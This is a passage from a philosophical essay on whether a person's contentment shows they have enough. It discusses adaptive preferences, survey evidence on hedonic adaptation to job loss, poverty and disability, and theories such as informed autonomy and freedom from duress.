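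### Why it is often sensible to adjust

Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection. In the 1987 article he grants that contentment can come from dullness or diffidence, that a person may be free of resentment and ambition only because he has a slavish character, and that someone can be content merely by default. In footnote 26 he adds that discouragement, or a wish to avoid frustration, may lead people to settle for too little, so we can't presume that someone's satisfaction is reasonable just because he doesn't complain. But he also says that a person's having fitted his desires to his circumstances isn't evidence that something has gone wrong.

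The footnote fits poorly with the view Mitchell reports, that less is enough for someone who has come to want less. That view fits the actual reading, on which it doesn't matter why the person wants less. Because the footnote leaves open whether a person who has adjusted has done so reasonably, it fits the reasonable reading instead.

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, defends adjustment more strongly, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Almost everyone forms their preferences within a limited range of options. Someone who grows up on an island may come to love sailing, and a surgeon whose hands have become unsteady may find she enjoys teaching. It would be strange to tell them they don't really want these things. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to separate such preferences from unworthy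 ones. The surgeon can consider her preference for teaching, including how she came by it, and still endorse it.

This works well for the surgeon but badly for Friedman's obedient wife, who might also stand by her preferences after thinking about them. If she has adapted both her wants and the standards she judges them by, further reflection may only produce the same answer.

Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling. He argues that if they are, the reason can't be that they are adaptive. An invented comparison supports him. One woman has resigned herself to work that damages her lungs because there is no other job. Another liked the same work from the start, though she could have had a safer job. Both have the same medical reason to want different work. The second may have a weaker complaint against the employer,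 but only because she could have taken the safer job. Learning that one of them adapted adds little once we know what the work does to each woman and what her alternatives were. A defender of contentment can use Dorsey's argument against Elster, who objects to the cause of the want, but not against Sen, whose objection would apply to both women.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), questions whether deprived people have adapted as thoroughly as outsiders suppose. They often adapt in some parts of life but not others. A woman might leave the best food to her husband and still fight for her daughter's schooling. Apparent acceptance may also be a reasoned bargain, as when a woman goes along with a practice that harms her because marriage requires it and unmarried women where she lives can't support themselves. Khader doesn't take this to mean that the woman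 is doing well. She still regards a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. But she wants outsiders to deliberate with the people concerned before deciding that they hold such preferences.

If Khader is right about the bargain, the woman who made it may never have been content in Frankfurt's sense. She would like something better but has no safe way to pursue it, much like the tenant whose landlord punishes complaints. A careful, private conversation might reveal this. Some supposed counterexamples to the contentment test may therefore be cases where nobody has properly found out whether the person is content.

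Outsiders can also be wrong about people who really are content. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and non-disabled people often put this down to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes, who defends such testimony in *The Minority Body* (2016), objects that this explanation assumes that disability in itself makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. When a gay man says he is glad to be gay, we don't reply that he has just got used to his disadvantages. Davies, who cites Barnes, adds that people who become disabled may adapt by reflecting critically on their new capacities and identities, and that something would be seriously wrong if nobody's preferences ever changed with their circumstances.

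Testimony can still be wrong, but an observer who wants to set it aside needs a reason that does more than restate their own view of the person's life. An observer has such a reason in Mara's case, because her infection may get worse and kill her. Someone who sets aside a deaf man's contentment may be able to cite only his deafness.

Davies treats contentment as only one part of having enough, so he can allow that people who have adapted to bad conditions still have claims on other grounds. If two people live in equally bad conditions and only one finds them intolerable, that person is worse off in one respect and has a stronger claim to help, but the other still has a claim.

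That is reasonable up to a point, but it can leave contented people waiting indefinitely. Suppose a neighbour moves into a room as damp as Mara's and can't stand it, and the provider has one dry flat to give away. The flat goes to the neighbour. If more newcomers arrive each year, Mara may never get a dry flat, and she may have stopped minding the damp because nobody ever offered her anything better. Davies concedes a similar problem on a larger scale. Privileged people are used to more, so attending to how people feel about their lives tends to preserve existing inequalities. He suspects the only complete cure would be to ignore people's own assessments, which he thinks would be worse.

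### Two women in the same village

Clare and Dora live in identical rooms in the same village. Each has a bed, a stove and plain food, and they are equally content. Either could move to a town two days away, where a provider would give her three times as much. Clare grew up in the town and left it after taking a vow of simplicity. Dora was born in the village and does not know that anyone has more.

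The example includes the town because a person's holdings include her options. If Clare could return to a richer life and Dora could not reach one, their holdings would differ. Sen similarly distinguishes someone who is fasting from someone who is starving, since both go without food but only the person fasting could eat. Here both women could leave, although the option may be worth little to Dora while she doesn't know about it.

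On the attitude-only test, both have enough. Most people will probably feel surer about Clare because, in Elster's terms, she planned her character. *Sour Grapes* has an epigraph, attributed to S.-C. Kolm, which says that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had seen that desire itself is an illusion, instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. Clare has no illusions about the town, since she knows that its hot baths are pleasant and has stopped wanting them.

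Dora's case is harder for Elster's account to explain. Her wants never shrank, because she never had larger ones, and frustration never led her to disparage anything. Colburn's idea of covert influence fits her better. She is content partly because she doesn't know about the town, and she couldn't discover this without learning about the town.

If what matters is the kind of life each woman has, their situations are much more alike. If their food is adequate and their rooms are dry, neither is deprived. If both have chest infections and the village has no doctor, both are deprived, and Clare's vow doesn't make her infection any less dangerous. The vow may affect what other people should do. They should offer both women a doctor and respect Clare's answer if she refuses, whereas Dora has not yet been offered anything to refuse.

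Nussbaum would ask why Dora never heard of the town. Perhaps few travellers come that way. But if the village elders kept girls out of school so that they would stay and work, Dora has a complaint against the elders, even though her room is just as comfortable either way.

Suppose somebody now tells Dora about the town, takes her to see it and brings her home. She might decide that she prefers the village, which would make her like Clare in almost every way that matters here, or she might be furious. Her contentment before the trip could have been exactly the same in either case, so examining it more closely would not have shown how she would react.

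The visit is an imperfect test too. Dora's anger would show that she now wants more, but people can come to want more than they have good reason to, as Leo does when he thinks about a fifth house. Elster sees another drawback in letting people try every alternative. He suggests that people who spent every other year in the countryside would choose between country and city with better information but would have less substance as persons.

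Someone who agrees with Dorsey could say the two women were alike all along, and that we feel surer about Clare only because her contentment is better evidence. This is a good argument. Clare has lived both ways, so when she says the village is enough for her, we learn something about how it compares with the town. Dora can tell us only that she doesn't mind it. If the rooms are dry and nobody is ill, Dora may well have enough too, but her contentment is weaker evidence of it.

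### What would make contentment reasonable

A defender can accept most of this by dropping the "actual" and "either" readings and saying that only reasonable contentment matters, but must then explain what makes contentment reasonable. Frankfurt's article gives the beginnings of an answer. The contented person Frankfurt admires has evaluated his circumstances intelligently and with insight. Without comparing them with alternatives, he may consider only whether they leave him resentful, regretful or driven to change. If they don't, he may approve of his own readiness to be content, given what he understands about himself and what is important to him.

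Clare could approve of her own contentment, but so could Friedman's wife and Dora, who is not dull and may know herself very well. Approval is a further attitude, and whatever has lowered a person's wants may also have shaped what she approves of. Her approval is therefore not an independent check on whether her contentment is reasonable.

The defender has to explain how someone can be sincerely and thoughtfully content and still have good reason not to be. Mara's infection has to count as a reason even if she dismisses it, and Jayamma's lower wage has to count even if everyone around her thinks it normal. Both would count under a list of things that everyone has reason to want, such as Nussbaum's. But if the list settled every question about who has enough, there would be no need to ask people whether they were content, and asking them was a large part of the test's appeal. So the defender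 also has to say which questions a person's own attitude settles, which presumably include the nurse's garden and Clare's hot baths. The defender must then explain why the nurse's attitude should settle the question if she has thought about what she cares about, but perhaps not if she gave up on gardens when she saw what they cost.

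## What studies show about adjustment and about what people call enough

How much we can infer about Ana's holdings from her contentment depends on how far people get used to what they have. Psychologists and economists have studied this, mostly by asking thousands of people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. The answers show how satisfaction changes when nobody is deliberately trying to influence it.

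Life satisfaction differs slightly from contentment in Frankfurt's sense, which means having no active interest in getting more. Someone might rate their life 6 out of 10 and be content in this sense, or rate it 9 and still be determined to get more. But researchers have decades of data on satisfaction and very little on contentment.

### The treadmill

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people live on a hedonic treadmill, where good and bad events change their happiness only temporarily. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that in classical theories of this kind, well-being always returns to a baseline, often called a set point. Davies traces both expensive tastes and adaptive preferences to this process, since people can get used to large gains as well as large losses.

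The best-known early evidence, a 1978 study, was thin. It compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 other people, and also surveyed 29 people whom accidents had left paraplegic. An article in the NZ Herald points out that the samples were too small to rule out the winners being substantially happier, and that the accident victims were less happy than other people. Comparing different people at one time is also weak evidence because the groups may have differed beforehand. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues give the example that outgoing people may be more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries, so people with such injuries may have been unusually happy before them.

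### Losing work, income or health

Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each person's answers from different years. They used a German household survey that asked people every year from 1984 to 2003 to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The main sample had over 130,000 answers, and 1,087 men and 1,019 women became unemployed during the survey. The table gives the estimated change in satisfaction for people who stayed unemployed.

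| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

If people adjusted to unemployment, the numbers would shrink towards zero, but the men's hardly do. The last two figures for women are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but few women stayed unemployed that long, so these figures are weak evidence of recovery. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Those who lost their jobs moved back towards their earlier satisfaction but on average did not fully regain it, even after they were working again.

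The estimates in the table already adjust for household income, so they measure an effect of unemployment beyond the lost wages. That effect matters here because we are supposing that a provider could replace everyone's income but hardly anyone would have paid work. The unemployed Germans had lost something that most people around them still had, so we can't tell from them how people would feel if nobody worked. Still, it would be rash to assume that replacing people's income would be enough to make them content.

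Clark and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that people adjusted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Widowhood caused the largest immediate fall in life satisfaction of all the events they studied, and most of that fall had disappeared after two years. Their sample included only 123 widowers and 377 widows, though, and failing to reject complete adjustment does not establish it. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review of panel research, however, lists divorce and the death of a spouse, along with unemployment and disability, as events with lasting effects.

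Research on poverty bears more directly on whether people have enough. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, studied almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the deeper their poverty, and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. This lasting drop supports using contentment as evidence of whether people have enough.

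The findings on disability are more mixed. In one national panel, 679 people became disabled, and researchers had an average of about seven years of their answers from before the disability and seven from after. In a second panel, 272 people did. Happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with little adaptation afterwards. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and is about 1.8 points among the men in the German survey.) But other researchers analysed one of the same panels with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation.

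Some of the disagreement may come from grouping very different conditions together. In *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, people whose disability lasted for a single period recovered quickly and completely, whereas those with severe disabilities that persisted for three years or more showed little recovery even after ten. Poole (2022), using British data from 2009 to 2018, found that severity most influenced how much satisfaction changed. Short but severe disabilities lowered it by around half a point on a seven-point scale in the first year. If researchers average people who have got better with people who haven't, the group will seem to adjust to disability because some of its members are no longer disabled.

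Recent studies confirm the initial fall in well-being but don't settle how long it lasts. In *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (2025), Kohler and Vanhoutte followed more than 3,500 older Europeans from before they first had difficulty with an everyday activity such as washing or dressing. Life satisfaction and two other measures of well-being declined substantially when the difficulty began. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) gives more support to the hedonic treadmill. In German data, events outside people's control, such as bereavement and serious illness, no longer predicted lower satisfaction over two-year intervals. But that category again mixes losses people may recover from with losses they may not.

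Another 2026 paper, *Longitudinal Changes in Subjective Well-Being and Loneliness in Parkinson's Disease*, reports stable happiness and life satisfaction over one year in people with Parkinson's disease and in people with dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. Everyone was already ill at the start, so we can learn little from this about how becoming ill affected them.

The effects of gains can last as well. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-run effects of lottery wealth on psychological well-being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players and compared winners of larger and smaller prizes. An extra $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and they found no evidence that the effect faded over time. This is evidence against the treadmill, but the effect is very small. In the German survey, a man's first year of unemployment lowered his satisfaction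 by about 0.43 standard deviations, more than ten times as much, although the two surveys are only roughly comparable.

### Disabled people who say their lives are good

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why many people with serious, persistent disabilities report a good quality of life when most outside observers think their daily lives undesirable. They interviewed 153 disabled people, using both planned questions and freer conversation. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent.

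This is compatible with the evidence that severe disability lowers satisfaction for years, because the panels measure how much a person's satisfaction changed, whereas Albrecht and Devlieger recorded how people rated their lives at the time of the interview. The most common answer in the German survey was 8. Someone who falls from 8 to 7 and stays there has not fully adjusted, but may still sincerely call their life good.

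An observer who assumes that a disabled person must be miserable will be wrong about more than half of the people Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed. But if a disabled woman says her life is good, a provider can't conclude that losing the use of her legs did her no harm, or that she has no claim to a wheelchair or a ramp. Nearly 46 per cent of those interviewed did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent. That percentage doesn't show how much of their dissatisfaction came from the disability itself and how much from poor housing, lack of money or the way other people treated them.

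### The income people call just enough

It is also possible to ask people directly what would be enough. In the 1970s the economist Bernard van Praag and his Dutch colleagues developed a way of drawing a poverty line from people's own answers. In one version, the head of a household names the after-tax income that they would consider the absolute minimum in their own circumstances, below which they could not make ends meet. Larger households name more, as one would expect, but so do richer ones. For households of a given size, the relation is roughly

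log(*m*) = *a* + *b* log(*y*),

where *y* is the household's actual income, *m* is the income named, and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the survey. The slope *b* measures how closely people's idea of the minimum follows what they have. If *b* is 0, everybody names the same sum, whatever their income. If *b* is 1, the sum rises in full proportion to income. This is the case that Elster's objection describes, in which Ana's threshold falls along with her holdings.

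When *b* is between 0 and 1, there is one income at which people name exactly what they have, so that *m* = *y*. The economists took this as the poverty line, on the grounds that people living at about that level know best what a minimal income is like. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and the two are equal at 20,000. Then

*m* = 20,000 × (*y* / 20,000)^0.6.

Someone with an income of 10,000 says about 13,200 would be enough, and someone with an income of 40,000 says about 30,300. The second person has four times the income but names an amount only 2.3 times as large. The first person is 10,000 below the line of 20,000 but feels only 3,200 short.

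The slope of 0.6 is an illustration, and the real slope varies by country. People's answers follow their income less closely in the United States than in the Netherlands. If the slope were 0.4 and the crossing point stayed the same, the poorer person would name about 15,200 and the richer about 26,400.

On these figures, adjustment hides much of a shortfall but not all of it, so someone on 10,000 would still say they had too little. But people also differ in temperament. An undemanding woman might always give a figure for "enough" that is a quarter below what is typical for her income. On 10,000 she would say about 9,900 and seem to have enough. If her neighbours all said 20,000 regardless of their incomes, she would say 15,000, and her shortfall would be obvious. Partial adjustment therefore makes it much easier for ordinary differences between people to hide poverty.

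The slope comes from comparing households with different incomes at one time, so it doesn't show directly that people adjust. Richer households may have larger rents and mortgages that they can't quickly reduce, and people who think they need a lot may work harder to earn it. Van Praag's earlier work bears more directly on adjustment. Clark and colleagues report that he found in 1971 that the more people had earned in the past, the higher the incomes they attached to labels such as "good" and "sufficient". He called this preference drift. "Sufficient" is also closer than "making ends meet" to Frankfurt's standard.

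### How much money an ideal life would need

If everyone had unlimited wants, as economists often assume, nobody would ever be content with their holdings and a threshold based on contentment would be out of reach. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this assumption on 7,860 people in 42 community samples. They asked people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that people chose a prize in an imaginary lottery so that the work or risk of getting rich wouldn't put them off. The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the researchers told people that the odds were the same for every prize.

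In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the largest prize ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries, with Indonesia near the top of that range and Britain below 20 per cent. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports that $1 million spread over forty years is only $25,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, $10 million is $250,000 a year, a large but finite income.

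An ideal life is more than enough by Frankfurt's standard, so these sums are better read as a generous upper limit on what most people would need to be content. The people who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, so they were not necessarily like Leo, with his four houses. However, they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

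Bain also reports that the answers didn't vary meaningfully with socioeconomic status, which is surprising if people's idea of enough rises with their income. The tenfold steps between prizes may partly explain this. In the example with a slope of 0.6, quadrupling someone's income a little more than doubles the sum they name, so most people would still choose the same prize. People's picture of an ideal life may also depend less on their present income than their idea of a minimum does.

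The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people's wants keep growing as they get richer. He used an American survey from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. By his account, people wanted about two more goods than they had, and the gap stayed the same as incomes rose. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third already had everything they wanted from the list, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants.

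The reanalysis is still a preprint. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain says reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything people might want. The objection is fair, because someone who owns all ten may still want a yacht. Bain replies that Easterlin's conclusion rests on the same list, and that only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The reply weakens the case for insatiable wants, but it doesn't show that the other half were content.

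### What an answer reveals about holdings

To test how informative satisfaction is, one could take two otherwise similar people, only one of whom has suffered a particular loss, and guess that the less satisfied one suffered it. If satisfaction were unrelated to the loss, the guess would be right half the time. If answers follow a bell curve, the effects described above imply that it would be right about 62 per cent of the time for a man in his first year of unemployment, and between 61 and 82 per cent for someone who had become disabled. Guessing that the more satisfied of two lottery players had won an extra $100,000 would be right about 51 per cent of the time.

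So satisfaction is some evidence of what people have, but how strong that evidence is depends heavily on what they have lost or gained. If a provider took a thousand units from somebody, their reported satisfaction might change very little, whereas taking away their work could lower it for years. A sharp, lasting drop in satisfaction probably means something is wrong, but someone whose satisfaction stays high or recovers may still have lost a good deal, as a widow has even when her answers return to where they were.

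It is also hard to know what the answers mean. Suppose a man rates his life 8 before a stroke and 8 again three years later. He may feel as good as he used to. He may have come to care about different things, such as his garden instead of his career. Or he may now be using the scale differently, so that 8 means "good for someone who has had a stroke". Comparing people with themselves, as Clark and colleagues did, removes the effect of lifelong habits, such as never giving anything a 10, but it can't detect a change in what a person means by 8. If some apparent adjustment is a change in how people use the scale, they have adjusted less than it appears, and an observer who relies on their ratings will miss their remaining dissatisfaction.

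People also drop out of long surveys, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they could only guess how those people adjusted afterwards. A more serious gap is that these studies leave out people who never had more. To measure adjustment, researchers need answers from before a loss, so they study Germans who lost their jobs, or people who lost the ability to walk. Their results fit Elster's fox better than Dora, who has known only her village. The finding that people in Germany don't get used to becoming poor is therefore no evidence that Dora would mind being poor, or that Jayamma would have reported any dissatisfaction with her wage at the brick kiln.

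## Adding conditions on how contentment arose and on what people have

People can be content with too little, but that doesn't mean their contentment counts for nothing. A defender of the contentment test can add an origin condition, which is a requirement on how the contentment came about, or an objective floor, which is a minimum of goods or freedoms that others owe a person whatever that person's attitude. Suppose a hypnotist stops a woman minding her damp room. Under an origin condition, her contentment no longer shows that she has enough, because hypnosis produced it. Under a floor that includes a dry room, she is owed one, and so is her neighbour, who was never hypnotised.

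### Content for good reason

Huseby's requirement that people be content for good reason works as a condition on how their contentment arose. According to Davies, people who are content because somebody manipulated them don't meet it.

A good reason might be one that explains why a person is content or one that justifies it. Suppose the hypnotist has a second client, a woman with a sound flat, savings and close friends. She has ample justification for being content, but hypnosis explains her contentment. Mara, in her damp room, may be content without anyone having influenced her, but her untreated infection leaves little to justify it. A person is presumably content *for* a good reason only if the things that justify her contentment also produced it. That is stricter than the "both" reading of Frankfurt's definition, which the hypnotist's second client would satisfy.

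An observer can check this roughly by asking what would happen if the facts changed. If the nurse would start to mind once her flat became damp, having a dry flat is probably part of why she is content. If Ana would be just as content with 60 units as with 80, the units are probably not the reason. The check sometimes gives the wrong result. Clare would also be content with less, but this is because of her vow of simplicity, and nobody has manipulated her.

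### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner worked out a fuller condition in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argues that a person's life goes well for them when they are satisfied with it, as long as their satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

To be informed, people need to know only the facts about their lives that would change how satisfied they are. Sumner's example is a woman who relies on the devotion of a partner who is deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were not good after all, or she may be glad of them anyway, and Sumner leaves that judgment to her. One can check this condition by telling people what they don't know and seeing whether they are still satisfied. Taking Dora to the town was such a check. If she comes home furious, her earlier contentment was not informed in Sumner's sense, but if she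 comes home happy, her ignorance of the town didn't matter.

Sumner treats people's reports as autonomous unless there is reason to suspect indoctrination, brainwashing or similar conditioning. He accepts an upbringing if it leaves people able to criticise their values, including those it gave them. Checking for autonomy would therefore mean looking at what others did to a person and whether she can still question it. Because Sumner presumes autonomy when there is no sign of conditioning, he would also accept a person's report if a provider had changed her wants without leaving a trace.

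In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), the philosopher John Christman argued that a want is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they been paying attention. When they consider this, they must be minimally rational, not deceiving themselves, and free of anything, such as hypnosis or some drugs, that interferes with their ability to reflect. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether, after thinking about how the want arose, they would feel alienated from it, in the sense of wishing to disown it.

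The later version seems better. Suppose a man's harsh father forced him to practise the piano. He hates what his father did and would have resisted it if he could, but he loves playing. The earlier version implies that this love might not be his own, which is hard to believe, while the later version counts it as his own because he doesn't want to be rid of it. To apply this to contentment, one would tell a person how they came to want so little and see whether this makes them reject their modest wants.

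Colburn's account of adaptive preferences, which treats covert influence as the problem, suggests checking instead whether the influence works only while the person is unaware of it. Suppose a man learns that he likes a brand of coffee because of an advertisement he saw as a child. If the liking disappears once he knows, the advertisement was working covertly. If he is angry to learn this but still craves the coffee, he seems to have no complaint under Colburn's condition, but he has one under Christman's because he would like to be rid of the craving.

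### When the same influence produces the approval

Suppose a provider persuades Ana, who used to want 100 units, to be content with 80. In the same conversations, it persuades her that a wise provider is being kind when it steers people's wants. She then sees a complete record of what happened. She understands it, reasons well and isn't deceiving herself, but she judges it by standards the provider gave her, and she is grateful. She passes Christman's test, although she would have been appalled a year earlier.

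Alfred Mele described a similar case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to work over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires experts who secretly give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth wakes up, considers her new devotion and endorses it wholeheartedly. Ann and Beth now have the same values in the relevant respects, and both approve of them equally. Mele concludes that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, so the difference has to lie in their histories.

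Requiring Ana's standards to be free of outside influence would not help, because everyone's first standards come from parents, teachers and neighbours. We also cannot require her to approve of her standards using further standards, and of those using others, and so on, because nobody could finish. An origin condition has to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence without relying entirely on what the person now thinks.

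Earlier selves are often wrong, so letting the earlier Ana decide is not a reliable test, even though her standards predate the conversations. A man who has stopped drinking may be glad that his friends wore him down, though at the time he would have vetoed everything they did. And if a provider has been talking to someone since early childhood, there may be no earlier self with independent standards to consult.

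Sumner's requirement suggests checking whether Ana can still criticise her values. It is reassuring if she can explain why someone might object to being steered and say what would make her object. Christman's 2009 account adds that a person's acceptance should hold up under varied conditions, so one might also ask her after she has spent a few months away from the provider, among people who disagree with it. This would catch approval that depends on the provider's presence, but not a lasting change in one of her premises, because someone can reason well from a premise that another agent has planted.

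A better reply, I think most readers would agree, is to

apply Colburn's idea to the moment of the influence itself. Suppose the provider had told Ana at the start that it meant to lower her wants and save itself 20 units. If the conversations would then have failed, they relied on concealment, whatever she thinks of them now. Her present gratitude has no bearing on this. The check does need someone who knows what the provider did and why, and it lets through any influence so strong that a warning would have made no difference.

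One could also accept Ana's approval and ask nothing further. Frankfurt might have done so, since in his work on free will he denied that people's responsibility depends on how they came to have the desires they identify with, even if someone else produced those desires. But whether a person is responsible is a different question from what others owe them. Beth may be fully responsible for the articles she now writes and still have a complaint against the dean.

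If the check on concealment is the best of these replies, an origin condition depends more on facts about what somebody did to Ana than on her opinion of her history. That makes the condition harder to apply, since she can't supply those facts herself, but it still doesn't require anyone to decide what is good for her.

### How much is enough when contentment doesn't count

If we reject Ana's contentment with 80 units, we still don't know how much she should have. Perhaps it is 100, the amount she used to want. But Dora has no earlier want we could use this way, and neither do people who have lived with a provider all their lives.

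Huseby offers a condition that would fill this gap, although he introduced it for another purpose. Hiebert reports that Huseby considered someone who could not be content without plover's eggs and an antique clarinet. To avoid implying that this person is owed such luxuries, Huseby said that people have enough if their level of welfare gives them a reasonable chance of being content, even if they are not, provided most people at that level would be. By this standard Leo also has enough, since most people with four houses could be content without a fifth.

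Applying this idea to Ana would mean finding out how many people like her are content at each level. Suppose 30 out of 100 would be content with 80 units and 75 out of 100 with 100 units. If a reasonable chance means better than even, 80 is too little for her and 100 is enough, whatever she says. Persuading Ana alone would barely change the figures. But if the provider tried to persuade all 100 people and 90 became content with 80 units, 80 would count as enough for everyone in the group. The figures would therefore have to come from people the provider had not influenced, and there might be none left.

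Hiebert objects that what gives most people a reasonable chance of contentment may not be enough for people with unusual needs. She imagines someone with a disease that makes their skin tear at the slightest touch, who can be content in bed only with the finest silk sheets. Most people would be content with cotton, so Huseby's rule seems to deny this person the silk. Huseby could compare this person only with others who have the disease, but Hiebert finds it hard to see why he shouldn't then compare the lover of plover's eggs only with people who share that taste.

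The two cases differ because the disease gives the person a reason to want silk that anyone can recognise, while a taste for plover's eggs doesn't give that sort of reason. Huseby can say this, but he is then judging people's reasons by a standard that doesn't depend on whether they are content. Someone who accepts such a standard might wonder whether to start from it rather than from contentment.

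### Freedom from duress

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) do start there in *Freedom from Duress*. They hold that people have enough when they are free from duress. In law, duress is pressure, such as a threat of violence, that can excuse a crime. Axelsen and Nielsen use the word for significant pressure in central areas of life that would impede "any normal human being's ability to succeed in a similar situation".

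The central areas are those that matter in any human life, including health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. People need a real opportunity in each area, whether or not they use it. A woman who could see a doctor but chooses not to is not under duress, and nobody may force her to go.

Good opportunities in one area do not make up for poor ones in another. If a person's holdings in the central areas are *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ and the floors are *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ, the person has enough only if *h*ᵢ ≥ *f*ᵢ for every *i*. For example, if there are five areas, each with a floor of 5, a woman who scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 does not have enough, even though her total of 38 is higher than the 25 of a man who scores 5 in every area and does have enough. The scores are only an illustration, since Axelsen and Nielsen deny that one scale can measure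 both health and social status.

Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, explains why single numbers for welfare can mislead. If a level of 5 stands for a stable income, good health, decent housing, an autonomous life and good schools for one's children, it is hard to say what a level of 1,000 could stand for. Nobody can have two hundred times as much of all these things, even if they can have two hundred times as much money. The warning also applies to Ana's 100 units, which are easier to imagine as money than as a whole life.

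In some areas, how much a person has depends on how much others have. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives each aristocrat a second vote and leaves everyone else with one. The commoners have as many votes as before, but they have lost influence and standing, so they are under duress. But a decent flat doesn't become inadequate merely because someone else owns a mansion. If a provider made every decision in a town, the residents might have equal votes that changed nothing. Despite their equality, they would presumably still be under duress, because Axelsen and Nielsen count influence over one's social environment as a political freedom.

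They give two reasons for not relying on attitudes. First, people's preferences can fail to match what is valuable to them, because they have adapted to their circumstances, have absorbed false ideas about their own position or have expensive tastes. Second, one person's claim can create a duty for another only if both can accept its grounds as relevant. Anyone can see the relevance of needing medical care. Wanting something very much is not enough to create a duty, and their example is wanting to count blades of grass.

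Axelsen and Nielsen illustrate the point with two societies that have the same overall level of contentment or welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has adequate opportunities in all the central areas. In Squandaria, some people lack the means to be healthy, some have never learned to think critically and others endure disrespect, but superb facilities for counting grass make up the difference in welfare. A theory based only on contentment would rank the two societies equally, which they find implausible.

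A defender of contentment could answer part of this with an origin condition, which counts contentment only if it is informed and autonomous. People who have never learned to think critically may not meet it. But suppose a Squandarian knows that his health is at risk, has thought it over, and is content because he loves counting grass. His contentment seems to meet the condition. Anyone who still thinks his society owes him a doctor also needs a floor, a minimum that people must have however content they are.

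Nielsen sees a dilemma in how high to set such a threshold. Contentment seems too high a standard for identifying urgent need, while meeting basic needs seems too low to be all that people are owed. Freedom from duress is meant to fall between the two, since it requires enough to succeed in life and not merely to survive.

### What a floor costs

Anyone who applies a floor has to overrule some people's judgement that they already have enough. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that their view requires only opportunities, which people are free to ignore. They accept that their view is moderately perfectionist, meaning it allows a society to encourage some ways of life and discourage others.

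This reply is less reassuring when resources are limited. Axelsen and Nielsen say the Squandarians would have a claim to policies that improved their central opportunities at the expense of grass-counting. Nobody would force the enthusiast to see a doctor, but he might lose his favourite park to pay for the clinic. A provider with ample resources could build the clinic and keep the park. The objection would therefore be weaker if resources were plentiful than it is now, though an unwanted town council would still take up people's time.

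Someone also has to write the list and say how much of each item is enough. Hassoun (2021), in *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, complains that existing accounts of the threshold give policymakers too little guidance. Hiebert makes a similar complaint about Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which includes play. Nobody needs to be able to play all day to live adequately, but it is unclear how much play is enough. Axelsen and Nielsen want the list to stay open to public debate, so that a majority can't present its tastes as universal needs. Open debate is sensible among humans, but a provider that could persuade the public could lower the threshold by taking part.

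It can also be hard to decide whom to help first. Hiebert compares someone who lacks both contact with nature and the means to own property with someone who lacks only adequate food. She thinks a capability theorist who refuses to trade one item against another would help the first person, who lacks two items. That doesn't follow, because the theorist can refuse such trades without counting how many items each person lacks. Axelsen and Nielsen say that choosing whether to help an unhealthy person or an uneducated one is tragic, since either choice leaves someone under duress. Their view is more honest than a formula, but it gives no guidance on whom to help.

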